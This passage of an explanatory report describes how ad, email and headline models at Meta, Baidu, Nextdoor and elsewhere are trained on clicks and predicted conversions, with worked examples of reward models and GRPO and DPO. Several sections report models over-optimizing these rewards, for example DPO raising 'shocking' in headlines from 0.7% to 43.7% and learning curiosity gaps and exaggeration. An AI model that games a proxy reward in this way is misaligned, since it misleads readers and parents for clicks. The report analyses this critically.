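They also don't report how accurate the ads were, or whether the people who saw them were better or worse off. In *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a January 2025 guide for software developers, Meta doesn't guarantee that suggested text is accurate and makes advertisers responsible for previewing it. This is a real check, because the shop's owner knows whether the boots are waterproof. But the owner also profits from clicks, and so has some reason to leave an exaggeration in.

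### The wording or the audience

Jiang and colleagues argue that they can attribute a difference in CTR directly to the body text because everything else about the two ads is the same. This assumes that similar people saw both versions. The targeting settings determine only who may see an ad. Meta's delivery system selects who sees it from that group, and the researchers write that Multiple Text Options "automatically tests and optimizes" the versions.

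Suppose the shop has two texts for its boots, and the audience consists of keen hikers and everyone else. The delivery system predicts that text A will suit hikers and shows it to them more often.

| | Impressions that go to hikers | CTR among hikers | CTR among others | Overall CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 60% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Text B | 40% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

Text B has a higher click-through rate (CTR) than text A among hikers and among everyone else. Text A still has the higher overall CTR because a larger share of its readers are hikers, who click more often. A preference pair made from these records would train the reward model to score A higher. More impressions would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

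*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) shows that this problem, known as divergent delivery, can change the size of the measured difference between two ads and even reverse its direction. Braun and Schwartz had encountered it in 2018, when they used Facebook's testing tool to compare job ads for the City of Detroit. The tool randomly decided which of 14 ads each person was eligible to see, but the delivery system then chose which of the eligible people saw each ad.

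Over three weeks, Facebook showed the ads 533,161 times to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about domestic violence officers and 47.4% for ads about patrol officers. Those ads had different pictures, whereas the two ads in each AdLlama pair share one. The comparison between emotional and rational wording is closer to AdLlama's. The audience was 50.3% female for emotional appeals and 49.2% for rational ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

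This shift is small. If women clicked on an ad 4% of the time and men 2%, the shift would change the overall CTR by about 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the gap between 3.1% and 3.3%. Braun and Schwartz are more concerned about traits that advertisers cannot see, such as people's past clicks. The delivery system relies heavily on these traits, and Facebook does not break down test results by them.

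Other marketing researchers, including Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, have criticized how others in their field describe these tests. According to a summary of Braun and Schwartz's work in the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), the objection is to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments, not to the tests themselves.

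### The reply from Meta

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) used data that outsiders cannot get. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time. The team examined 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers had run on Meta's platforms and compared the audiences for each version on 86 characteristics. Fourteen were familiar ones such as age, gender and number of friends. The other 72 were numbers from the profile that Meta's system uses to match people with ads.

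Burtch and colleagues counted a difference between the two audiences as meaningful if their averages were more than 0.2 standard deviations apart. 22% of the comparisons exceeded this threshold, partly because many advertisers had given the two versions different target audiences or budgets. But the problem remained among tests with the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding for both versions. In these tests, 14.4% of comparisons exceeded the threshold when the advertiser's goal was conversions, and 5.1% when it was awareness. When the goal is conversions, the delivery system targets likely buyers, and different ads suit different buyers.

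Both sides agree that divergent delivery happens, but they disagree about whether it is a fault. Burtch and colleagues call it intentional, because an advertiser choosing between two ads wants to know how each will perform in normal use, including Meta's targeting. To study the wording alone, they recommend identical settings, a goal of reaching as many people as possible, a fixed place for the ad and a limit on how often each person sees it.

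Only three tests in the main sample met the researchers' strictest criteria, and none showed a meaningful difference. In 17 older tests of the same kind, about 3% of the comparisons on profile numbers showed one. The researchers still caution that nobody can guarantee balanced audiences.

Neither group studied Multiple Text Options, the source of AdLlama's training data. Its records probably resemble ordinary campaigns more than the strict tests, because advertisers used the feature to get results and it optimizes while the ads run. Jiang and colleagues don't mention randomly assigning people to versions, whereas the Alibaba researchers showed CTOP's titles with equal probability. Optimization may also have kept some of the most useful examples out of the data, since a text that starts badly may never reach 2,000 impressions.

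The reward model may therefore have learned, in part, which texts the delivery system shows to people who click a lot. The size of this bias is unknown. If the system treated similar texts in similar ways, the bias would not average out over 7 million pairs as random noise would.

The A/B test of AdLlama gives stronger causal evidence because the researchers randomly assigned which advertisers got the model. Access to AdLlama therefore caused the gain in clicks, though the size of the gain is uncertain. However, the same delivery system chose who saw the ads, so some of the gain could come from text that helped the system find different people who were already inclined to click. That would help advertisers almost as much as better wording, but it makes the gain weaker evidence that AdLlama learned to persuade. Showing both models' texts to randomly chosen people, instead of letting the delivery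 system choose, would settle whether AdLlama's text is more persuasive.

### After AdLlama

Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama in a single round on old records of human-written ads. As a possible next step, they suggested online reinforcement learning, in which clicks on AI-written ads would repeatedly feed back into training so that the model could discover styles no advertiser had tried. They also suggested weighting the reward by the chance that an advertiser would select the text, and balancing clicks against other aims, such as creativity and following the advertiser's instructions.

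Meta has said little about whether it took these steps. Nikulkov (2025) described the method in *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a software conference in November 2025. The abstract covers data collection, reward models and stable training, but gives no results for a newer model.

The best clues are in *Ad Account Ad Creatives*, a reference page for software developers that Meta updated in May 2026. It lists labels for where an ad's text came from. Meta doesn't explain the labels, so the readings below are guesses based on their names.

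| Part of the label | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| `LC_PPO_LLAMA3_V1` | A model based on Llama 3, the successor to Llama 2, and trained with PPO |
| `DEEPER_FUNNEL_PPO` | PPO training with a reward for steps closer to a purchase |
| `DEEPER_FUNNEL_PPO_HOOK_RM_V0` | The same, with a reward model (RM) that deals with attention-grabbing openings, or hooks |
| `PPO_TEXT_IMAGE_RM` | PPO training with a reward model that judges the text together with the picture |
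| `IF_MORL_25H2_PERSONA` | Multi-objective reinforcement learning from the second half of 2025, for text aimed at a type of customer |

Marketers call the path from seeing an ad to buying the product a funnel, and Burtch and colleagues use "lower-funnel" for goals such as conversion. "Deeper funnel" therefore suggests that Meta has trained ad-writing models on something closer to purchases than clicks are. This could be purchases themselves or an earlier step, such as adding an item to the shopping basket. The labels don't show how well these models work or how many advertisers use them.

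Many labels also end in "edited" or "unedited", which apparently records whether the advertiser changed the suggestion. These records could help Meta predict which texts advertisers will accept, as Jiang and colleagues proposed, but it is unclear whether Meta trains on them. Some newer labels contain "automation", and only some of those add "reviewed". If this means that some text now runs without an advertiser reading it, Meta has weakened the main check on false claims.

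In June 2026, Meta announced a tool that shows advertisers which of their ads are doing well, uses those results to generate new ads, and tests them. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's promise of "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next." That description would fit online reinforcement learning, but it would also fit a model that is given an advertiser's best ads in its prompt and writes similar ones without being retrained. *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (PPC Land, 2026), from an advertising news site, describes an improved Text Generation tool that uses past performance to suggest new angles. Neither article makes clear whether ad results are also used to train the model.

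More than 9 million small businesses used at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* (2026). That figure includes tools for pictures and video. Meta has also published a result from a large test of its video generator, in which advertisers who used the tool had conversion rates 3% higher than those who did not, according to PPC Land's *Meta Q1 2026 $56.3B revenue as AI tools double advertiser adoption* (2026). Meta does not appear to have published a comparable figure for AdLlama or any later model that writes ad text.

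## Baidu's search ads trained on predicted purchases

Baidu has described a reward beyond clicks in detail, whereas Meta's labels are only weak evidence of one. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Chinese search company trained a language model to write ads that a second model predicts will lead to conversions. It doesn't specify which actions count as conversions. Its three example ads all answer health questions, and for ads like these a conversion could be an enquiry to a clinic instead of a purchase.

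Such rewards are uncommon because conversions are scarce. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026), a paper on ads at Pinterest, reports that this scarcity made training directly on conversions unstable. That model selected ads rather than writing them.

### What the model is rewarded for

RELATE starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, and a dataset of 400,000 real search ads. The model receives a user's search query, the keywords the advertiser bids on and material from the landing page. It writes a title and a short description.

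A separate model predicts the click-and-conversion rate (CTCVR) of each new ad from the query, details of the ad and its text. Like the model of Ma and colleagues, it uses what it learns about clicks to help predict conversions. O'Brien and Liu (2021), in *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction*, found that several versions of this design gave similar benefits at Twitter. Because the two predictions share information, a high conversion score may largely reflect what makes people click. Wang, Luo and colleagues don't report how accurate their predictor is.

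The other rewards act as constraints. The "structural quality" rewards cover length and format, and the "semantic quality" rewards cover correctness, relevance and legal or reputational risk. A diversity penalty applies to phrases of two to ten words that the model uses too often, because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few phrases that score well and people respond less to an ad they have seen many times.

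### Scoring five ads against each other

Microsoft's self-critical training compared two ads for the same landing page. RELATE uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which extends the comparison to a larger group. According to Lambert, the method comes from DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. For each query, RELATE writes five ads, scores them and calculates an advantage for each:

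advantage = (the ad's score − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes an ad's words more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO compares each ad's reward with the group average, so it doesn't need the extra model that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. RELATE also keeps the usual KL penalty.

Here is a group of five boots ads with invented scores. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2.

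| Ad | Score for the whole text | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.5 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| E | 0.2 | −1.5 |

RELATE then adds penalties for single tokens. Suppose ad A contains the banned word "guaranteed", with an invented penalty of 2. That word gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and becomes less likely, while the rest of the ad keeps its +1.5. If ad C contains an overused phrase with a penalty of 1, the words in that phrase get −1 and the ad's other words stay at zero.

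If the penalty applied to the whole text instead, it might lower ad A's score from 0.8 to 0.4. The ad's advantage would fall to about −0.15, and training would discourage its good words along with the banned one. The conversion score still has to apply to the whole text, because the predictor rates only complete ads.

Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups whose scores barely differ. If the five scores were ten times closer together, the advantages would be the same. In advertising, a tiny gap in predicted conversions, which may be only predictor error, can therefore affect training as much as a large gap.

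### The price of the constraints

To see what each reward did, the researchers trained five versions of the model, adding one element at a time, and compared the versions after 150 training steps.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted CTCVR | Diversity | Semantic quality | Structural quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 | 0.834 |
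| Plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 | 0.824 |
| Plus correctness, relevance and risk | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.812 |
| Same rewards, with token-level penalties (RELATE) | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 | 0.815 |

The conversion reward raised predicted CTCVR to 3.5 times its earlier level, but the ads became much more repetitive and scored worse on correctness, relevance and risk. Adding the diversity reward removed about 40% of the gain in predicted conversions, and the semantic rewards removed another 42%. Moving some penalties to single tokens restored about 6% of it. The finished system kept 23% of the original gain, and its semantic quality was higher than before the conversion reward was added.

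Taken literally, these figures mean that the constraints removed three quarters of the extra conversions. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the 0.450% is likely to be over-optimization. The ads that Baidu ran, on which the predictor was trained, provide little basis for predicting how irrelevant or false ads would perform. Microsoft's penalty for unsupported claims removed a similar share of its model's gain in predicted clicks.

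The diversity penalty may also reduce conversions less than it seems to. The predictor scores each ad separately, so its scores don't reflect people growing tired of a phrase they see everywhere. The constraints also slowed the rise in predicted CTCVR, and longer training might have closed part of the gap. Baidu did not report live tests of the partial versions, so the effect on real conversions is unknown.

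Some of the conflict may come from the training method. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO loses information when engineers add several rewards together before calculating the advantage. In a group of two texts scored on two pass-or-fail tests, if the first text fails both, the second gets the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. If engineers instead calculate an advantage for each test and then add them, the second text gets twice the advantage for passing both as for passing one.

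Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan tried a similar separation in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, using a sales agent trained with simulated customers. Compliance rose from 64.1 to 66.7 out of 100, and simulated conversions rose from 24.1% to 24.4%. RELATE's token penalties also bypass the group calculation, and all four of its scores rose slightly when the researchers added them. With no repeated runs reported, changes this small could be due to chance.

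### Results in live search

Baidu tested two newer models against an older one that had learned from past ads with high click-through rates. The newer models were RELATE and an imitation model, which was made by supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on selected ads and had automatic checks on its output.

| Model | Texts that passed compliance screening | Diversity | Live CTCVR compared with the older model |
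|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73.00% | 0.75 | (baseline) |
| Imitation model | 82.70% | 0.72 | +5.25% |
| RELATE | 93.98% | 0.82 | +9.19% |

Both gains are relative to the older model, so RELATE's advantage over the imitation model is about 3.7% (1.0919 ÷ 1.0525 ≈ 1.037). More than half of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning.

The researchers call the gain statistically significant but don't give the number of impressions or the length of the test. If the older model's CTCVR were 0.062%, as in the boots example, detecting a 9.19% gain would take about 3 million impressions per version under the standard formula. Detecting the difference between RELATE and the imitation model would take about 17 million.

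The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the conversion reward. RELATE's ads were more varied and passed screening more often, and either change could have helped. The paper doesn't include a version of RELATE trained on predicted clicks with the same constraints, which would have shown whether rewarding conversions made a difference.

Baidu's automated system screens texts for risks and breaches of advertising rules. 17.3% of the imitation model's texts failed this screening, compared with 6.0% of RELATE's. Microsoft's judges checked each claim against the advertiser's page, but the RELATE researchers don't report doing so.

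Human judges also compared RELATE with the imitation model on 300 pairs of ads, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred RELATE in 49% of pairs, preferred the imitation model in 9% and saw no difference in the rest. They judged whether the text made sense and sounded natural, so the results are little evidence of whether RELATE's ads were more persuasive.

### An ad about short-sighted children

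One published pair of ads is for the query "how to correct myopia". The baseline ad, in the researchers' translation from Chinese, asks what to do if a child aged 5 to 15 has myopia and tells mothers to take it seriously. It then recommends an unnamed method to try at home for 15 minutes a day.

RELATE's ad for parents is titled "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction". The description begins, "Childhood myopia does not mean a lifetime of wearing glasses." According to the rest of it, treatment works only if parents use this window properly. Mild cases are said to need better eye-use habits, and moderate ones individually fitted lenses to slow the condition.

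The new ad is more informative than the old one, which offers a mystery cure. It also puts more pressure on the reader, since a parent who believes time is running out has a reason to act today. Its opening promises more than the ad later offers, because slowing myopia is not the same as doing without glasses. An ad like this could give a worried parent too much hope even if it passed a check for banned words.

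Wang, Luo and colleagues say that such ads strike a better balance between informing people and persuading them to convert. They chose the two examples themselves, so the examples don't show how typical these changes are.

### Conversions that the ad did not cause

The predictor is trained on records of what people did after seeing ads, and some of those conversions would have happened with any wording. Suppose large outdoor chains often write "free returns" in their ads, and also have low prices and an easy checkout. The records will show more purchases after ads with that phrase. The predictor's inputs include some details of each ad, but if they don't fully capture the chains' other strengths, it will attribute extra purchases to the phrase. RELATE could then favour "free returns" for a small shop that offers them, raising the predicted CTCVR without raising sales.

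Comparing five ads for the same query reduces error from differences in how likely searchers are to buy. Somebody who searches for "buy boots today" is likely to buy whatever the ad says, which raises all five scores. The comparison doesn't correct for a phrase that can score well just because it happens to appear in successful shops' ads.

Randomizing the texts, as Alibaba did for CTOP, avoids much of this problem, but Wang, Luo and colleagues don't say they did this for the predictor's data. Their live test is better evidence that the finished ads led to more conversions, but it cannot show which of the patterns the predictor learned were right.

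### Other systems that learn from sales

Few published ad-writing systems are trained with a conversion reward, and the systems most similar to RELATE write something different or get their reward from a different source.

Bu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGen*, trained a system at ByteDance that plans TikTok video ads, including scripts and selling points. Its reward came mainly from clicks. For fair comparisons, TikTok showed 12 videos for the same product at random, and the researchers used only videos with at least 1,000 impressions. In a live test against an imitation model, the trained system raised the click-through rate by 2.72% and the conversion rate by 2.63%. Together, these gains mean about 5.4% more conversions per impression, so rewarding clicks doesn't necessarily attract visitors who are less likely to buy.

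The researchers combined the click reward with a second one for human standards of quality, which also penalized clickbait. Adding it barely reduced predicted performance. Videos from the combined version beat the imitation model's in 60.5% of comparisons, compared with 61.0% for the model trained on the click reward alone. On quality, the combined version won 55.9% of comparisons, while the click-only model won 51.7%. However, the reward models used to score these comparisons had also guided the training, so the results could hide over-optimization.

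A sales chatbot called Javo learned from real conversations with customers. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026), who founded the company behind Javo, built 190,000 preference pairs from messages that sellers had sent at similar points in a conversation. The preferred message in each pair came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. These pairs share the weakness of Baidu's records, because a keen customer may buy no matter what the seller writes.

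Here too, constraints reduced sales skill only slightly. Javo's training included 34,000 examples that taught it, among other things, not to invent discounts or product claims. The full version scored 7.01 out of 10 on a sales benchmark, compared with 7.13 for a version trained without those examples and 5.73 for the model before training. The examples therefore reduced the gain in sales skill by less than a tenth. On a test of following shop policy, the full version scored 73% and the version without the examples scored 58%.

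Tannenbaum then ran a randomized test with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot. Compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same chat window, it raised conversions among people who used the chat by 21.6% and revenue per visitor by 16.9%.

These last two figures are hard to reconcile. Only about 8% of visitors used the chat, and the two chatbots looked identical until a visitor wrote a message, so all of the difference in revenue should come from that 8%. Those visitors would have to account for nearly four fifths of all revenue, unless Javo also persuaded them to spend much more per order. The paper had no independent statistical review, and someone without a stake in the product still needs to confirm its results.

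An ad-writing model could in principle learn directly from each sale instead of from a predictor's score. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated markets with a system that writes an ad and sets a price. The ad's revenue is the price if the simulated buyer purchases and zero otherwise. Training compares this revenue with what a demand model predicts for the other ads in the batch.

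In a simulator based on real marketplace listings, the trained ad-writing model raised expected revenue by 5.81% on average, with gains on 91 of 100 products. In one artificial market, revenue rose by 55.96%, entirely because the model learned to include the feature that the market's formula rewarded. The method can evidently find what simulated buyers like, but nobody has yet shown that it works on real buyers.

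A company can also improve sales results without putting sales in the reward. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained at Alibaba's travel site Fliggy to persuade hotel managers to change their prices. Its rewards came from human preferences, a language model acting as judge, and fixed rules against errors such as using internal jargon. In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the share of successful negotiations was 25.26%, compared with 19.32% for an older dialogue system. Some of that gain may come from using a more capable language model.

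## Marketing emails and news headlines trained on A/B tests

A company that sends its own emails can avoid much of the bias in Baidu's records by assigning subject lines to subscribers at random, so that no delivery system chooses who sees which version. Marketers have long used such A/B tests to pick a subject line, and each test also produces a preference pair.

### Learning from old email tests

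Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra used tests like these as training data in *Causal Alignment* (2024). Lee calls the trained model a "policy improvement operator", a reinforcement learning term for a procedure that takes one way of acting and returns a better one. Here it takes a marketing text and returns a more effective one. An old A/B test can supply a training example, with the losing subject line as the input and the winning line as the desired output. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) reports that that model's subject lines had a higher click-through rate (CTR) than human-written ones, but doesn't give the size of the gain.

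Loghmani also used Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about academic life, to show that without random assignment, scores can depend on when a text was posted. Users gave higher scores to answers posted on Mondays than on Fridays. The likely cause was heavier traffic early in the week, since questions showed the same pattern and their scores rose and fell with the number of views.

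Loghmani then put "Happy Monday!" at the start of every Monday answer and trained models on the altered data. The voting was already over, so the greeting could not have earned any votes. A model trained by imitation used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its answers to new questions, about the one in seven expected from copying the data. A model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer the higher-scored answers used it in 21.2%, having learned to treat the greeting as a mark of a good answer.

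A marketer who trains a model on old emails from different days runs the same risk. Subject lines from the week before Christmas will look more effective than they are because people are shopping anyway. An A/B test avoids this problem by sending both subject lines in the same week.

### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, emails its users posts that may interest them. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post. In 2023, the company tested subject lines written by ChatGPT, but at first they were no better.

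One post began "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", had only 56% of the original line's click-through rate, according to Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *Let AI Entertain You*. They note that ChatGPT's line was more informative but looked like a marketing phrase. The original may also have done better because it breaks off before the petition's purpose, so anyone curious about it has to open the email.

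The researchers used the results of such tests to build a reward model. For each post, one group of users got a subject line in the post's original words and another got one written by ChatGPT. They dropped posts with fewer than 300 sends and pairs whose click-through rates differed by less than 10%. This left about 50,000 training examples, and ChatGPT's line had the higher click-through rate in 40% of them. The researchers then fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a subject line was engaging, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

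Some posts had only a few hundred sends, so chance still decided many of the winners. The finished reward model picked the winner 66.9% of the time. If the original wording won 60% of the test pairs too, always choosing it would have been 60% accurate.

Nextdoor used the reward model to choose between finished texts. This technique, called rejection sampling or best-of-N, leaves the writing model unchanged. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024), which describes the same system, explains that users get ChatGPT's line only when the reward model accepts it, and otherwise get the original words.

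The reward model chose ChatGPT's line less often than that line won. It identified 37% of the cases in which ChatGPT's line won, and when it chose ChatGPT's line, it was right 67% of the time. If ChatGPT's line won 40% of the pairs, the model chose it in about 22% of them (0.40 × 0.37 ÷ 0.67). Nextdoor compared the options in live tests that measured sessions, or visits to the network.

| Source of the subject line | Sessions compared with the post's first words |
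|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes a new line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts the most interesting part of the post | −2.8% |
| As above, but only when the reward model approves | +1% |

Most of the improvement came from changing less of what users wrote. Telling ChatGPT to stay close to the user's words removed more than half of the loss, and the reward model then kept the original line in most cases. ChatGPT helped most when a post opened with an uninformative line. For example, "Good morning neighbors." did worse than a line from further down the same post, "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car".

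Zeng, Yang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a small GPT-3 model to write the subject lines, using the winning lines as training data. The reward model scored the fine-tuned model's lines at least as high as the original words in 84% of cases, but 72% of those lines were identical to the original. Users' own words had won most of the training pairs, so the fine-tuned model had largely learned to copy them. Nextdoor kept using ChatGPT to write the lines.

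### The Upworthy archive

Companies rarely publish their email tests, so academics have turned to news headlines. Upworthy, an American website known for viral stories, tested several headlines for most of its articles between 2013 and 2015, and the results are public as the Upworthy Research Archive. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) counts 150,817 versions from 32,487 tests, an average of about 4.6 per test. Each version was a headline, a picture or both. As *LOLA* (2024) explains, every version in a test had the same chance of appearing, and readers saw the article only after they clicked.

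Winning headlines are hard to predict even with randomized data. Loghmani trained a 12-billion-parameter model on pairs of headlines, and it scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *LOLA*, however, found that a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 did only slightly better than chance at picking the best headline in 17,681 tests. It therefore combines the language model with live experiments that adapt to their results. The two findings may differ because Loghmani used pairs with a known winner, and picking the best of several similar headlines is harder.

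The archive also shows why a website should compare headlines within a test and not across articles. Loghmani split the data into subsets and found that their average CTRs rose and fell together from month to month, with correlations of 96% to 97%. A model trained on raw CTRs could learn to favor topics that were in the news when CTRs were high, whether or not the headlines were well written.

### Winning by withholding and winning by stating

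Sudhir gives an example from the archive of two competing headlines for the same article about the death penalty. One was "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone". The other said that the execution of innocent people was reason enough to end the death penalty, and added "But This?"

| Headline | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the cost | 3,017 | 19 | 0.63% |
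| Ends with "But This?" | 2,974 | 26 | 0.87% |

The losing headline gives the reader a striking fact. The winning one hints at a fact but withholds it, a technique known as a curiosity gap. A reader who learned the price from the first headline and scrolled on got what they wanted, but the test counted this as a failure. It counted a click on the second headline as a success even if the reader left disappointed. A model trained on this pair would learn to replace the fact with a hint.

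Sudhir attributes the difference in CTR to framing, since the article was the same. But with only 26 clicks against 19, two equally good headlines would show a gap at least this large about 27% of the time. The pair is therefore weak evidence that teasing headlines get more clicks, though it does illustrate how the reward works.

Plain statements can also draw more clicks. One Nextdoor post opened with a bare web address, and ChatGPT's replacement, "Suspected gunman in deadly Roseville shootout escapes custody", drew more clicks. The reader knew the main news before opening the email and clicked to learn more. An offer can work the same way. A line that gives the price of a pair of boots will lose some curious readers, but those who click already know the price.

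### How click rewards produce clickbait

Clickbait is text that attracts clicks by exaggerating or withholding what the linked page says. *Clickbait?* (2019) openly trained a model to write it, using reinforcement learning to make Chinese news headlines more sensational. In one case, the model added "this is crazy" to a headline about house prices in the city of Baoding.

Training on Upworthy's records also pushes a model toward clickbait, because the site's editors wrote for clicks. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) credits Upworthy with inventing much of the clickbait style, including two-sentence headlines, odd punctuation and overly emotional language. Many of the site's tests compare one clickbait headline with another, so they give a model few examples of sober headlines doing well.

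Training can then greatly magnify a small advantage. *From What Works to Why It Works*, which grew out of a Yale project, reports that standard fine-tuning on the Upworthy tests raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Sudhir found that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common after plain DPO. The model also overused five words and dropped much of its rarer vocabulary.

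The formula behind DPO shows how this can happen. Suppose headlines with "shocking" earn a reward 0.47 higher than otherwise similar headlines, and β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the headline with the word would win only 62% of comparisons. But the ideal model under DPO multiplies the odds of using the word by exp(0.47 ÷ 0.1), or about 110, which would raise the share of headlines that use it from 0.7% to 44%.

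So the reward model may be right about every individual headline. Each A/B test compared a few headlines for one article, and none measured how readers respond when nearly half of all headlines are "shocking", or whether they come back the next week. A larger β would limit the drift, but it would also limit the useful changes.

### Teaching the model why a headline won

In Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, the remedy is to give the model reasons as well as results. A reason such as "readers like a story about one person" applies to many articles and can lead to many different headlines, while "shocking" is just a word that happened to do well. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes the method in a later form:

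1. A language model reads small batches of headline pairs from the A/B tests and proposes reasons why the winners won.
2. The researchers check each reason by measuring whether it improves the headlines that a model generates across the whole training set.
3. A search picks the combination of reasons that works best.
4. The chosen reasons go into a block of text that accompanies the headline pairs during fine-tuning with DPO.

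In this design, β still limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and the reasons influence the direction. *Words that work* took a similar approach earlier to drawing reasons from the archive. It used language models, other machine learning and psychology experiments to find features of language that might engage readers, then tested some of them on 1,600 further A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts.

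The Yale team worked with 23,437 headlines from the archive. Human evaluators preferred the new method's headlines 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5%. Excluding judgments that favored neither, they preferred the new method's headlines about 55% of the time. The new method also reduced clickbait, exaggeration and vocabulary loss, though the training did not directly target any of them. Its advantage was largest when training data was scarce.

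Neither a direct penalty for clickbait nor reasons from human experts did as well across all the measures. A penalty like Microsoft's, based on a list of risky phrases, probably works better for preventing false promises than for controlling style, because a model can always exaggerate in new ways.

The evidence for the new method is weaker on clicks than on quality. An evaluator who compares two headlines side by side is more like a paid rater than like someone scrolling through a news site. *From What Works to Why It Works* also includes curiosity gaps among its examples of validated reasons. The method can therefore produce fewer headlines with the word "shocking" and still teach a model to withhold the main fact.

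Other researchers have looked for changes that reduce harm without losing many clicks. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) used DPO to make news text more engaging without changing a publisher's editorial stance. The method changes features that are strongly linked to polarization but matter less for engagement. In unfinished work on ads and other marketing text, Lee found that closeness to a brand's usual voice was a useful proxy for safety and took fewer resources to evaluate. Requiring this closeness during generation improved the trade-off between safety and engagement.

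### What copywriting services promise

Companies were selling machine-written subject lines well before ChatGPT. Fortune (2016) described Persado, whose software used machine learning and a database of results from millions of marketing messages to suggest wording for particular groups of customers. Its founder, Alex Vratskides, said of human copywriters, "We almost always outperform their best efforts". The only support for this was Persado's own account of its trials with potential customers.

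Jacquard, a rival formerly called Phrasee, reports in a customer story that its subject lines for CAA Club Group, a Canadian motoring organization with 700,000 members, beat human-written ones 97% of the time and raised click rates by an average of 26%. It says it found the most effective tones and styles by testing language across the group's newsletters. These figures also come from the company selling the service.

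A win rate this high can overstate the software's advantage if the test includes several of its lines, as with Alibaba's product titles. If ten software lines ran against one human line and all were equally good, a software line would come first 91% of the time by chance. A fair comparison would pick the software's best line in one test, then run it against the human line in a new test.

Oracle, which sells marketing software, advises companies to keep at least one human-written line in every test. Tools that generate lines automatically start with no data on a company's own subscribers, and experienced copywriters who know the brand can write more effective ones.

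### Field experiments since 2025

Independent researchers have since tested AI-written emails on real customers. Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* describes three randomized trials that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran at Wine Access, an online wine shop whose newsletter features one bottle at a time. One trial ran from 24 February to 9 March 2025 with 9,000 customers in each group, according to its registration, *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II*.

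Across the trials, customers got emails by the shop's three writers, emails by an AI model, AI drafts edited by a person, or no newsletter. Dubé and Xu counted purchases and profit rather than clicks, and the group without a newsletter let them measure the sales that the emails caused.

In two trials, a custom model trained on the best-performing emails of the past five years did about as well as the human writers. In the third, Dubé and Xu gave a simple prompt to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, which had no training on the shop's results. Claude did significantly better than the writers, with projected annual profits of about $5.5 million on the featured wines, compared with $5 million.

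One of Claude's emails put the offer in its first line: "When a 99-point wine appears at $40, you pay attention." In their email, the human writers called the Syrah "one of the must-have red wines of the West Coast", which gives less reason to buy it that day. Both emails increased purchases, but the profit figures cover whole trials, so they don't show which opening sold more.

The trials also don't show that training on past winners is useless. They took place at different times, and Claude may have been a more capable model than the one behind the custom system. But the training data had the usual weakness of past winners, since the best-selling emails are partly the ones with the best offers. Old A/B tests between two emails about the same bottle would have been better training data.

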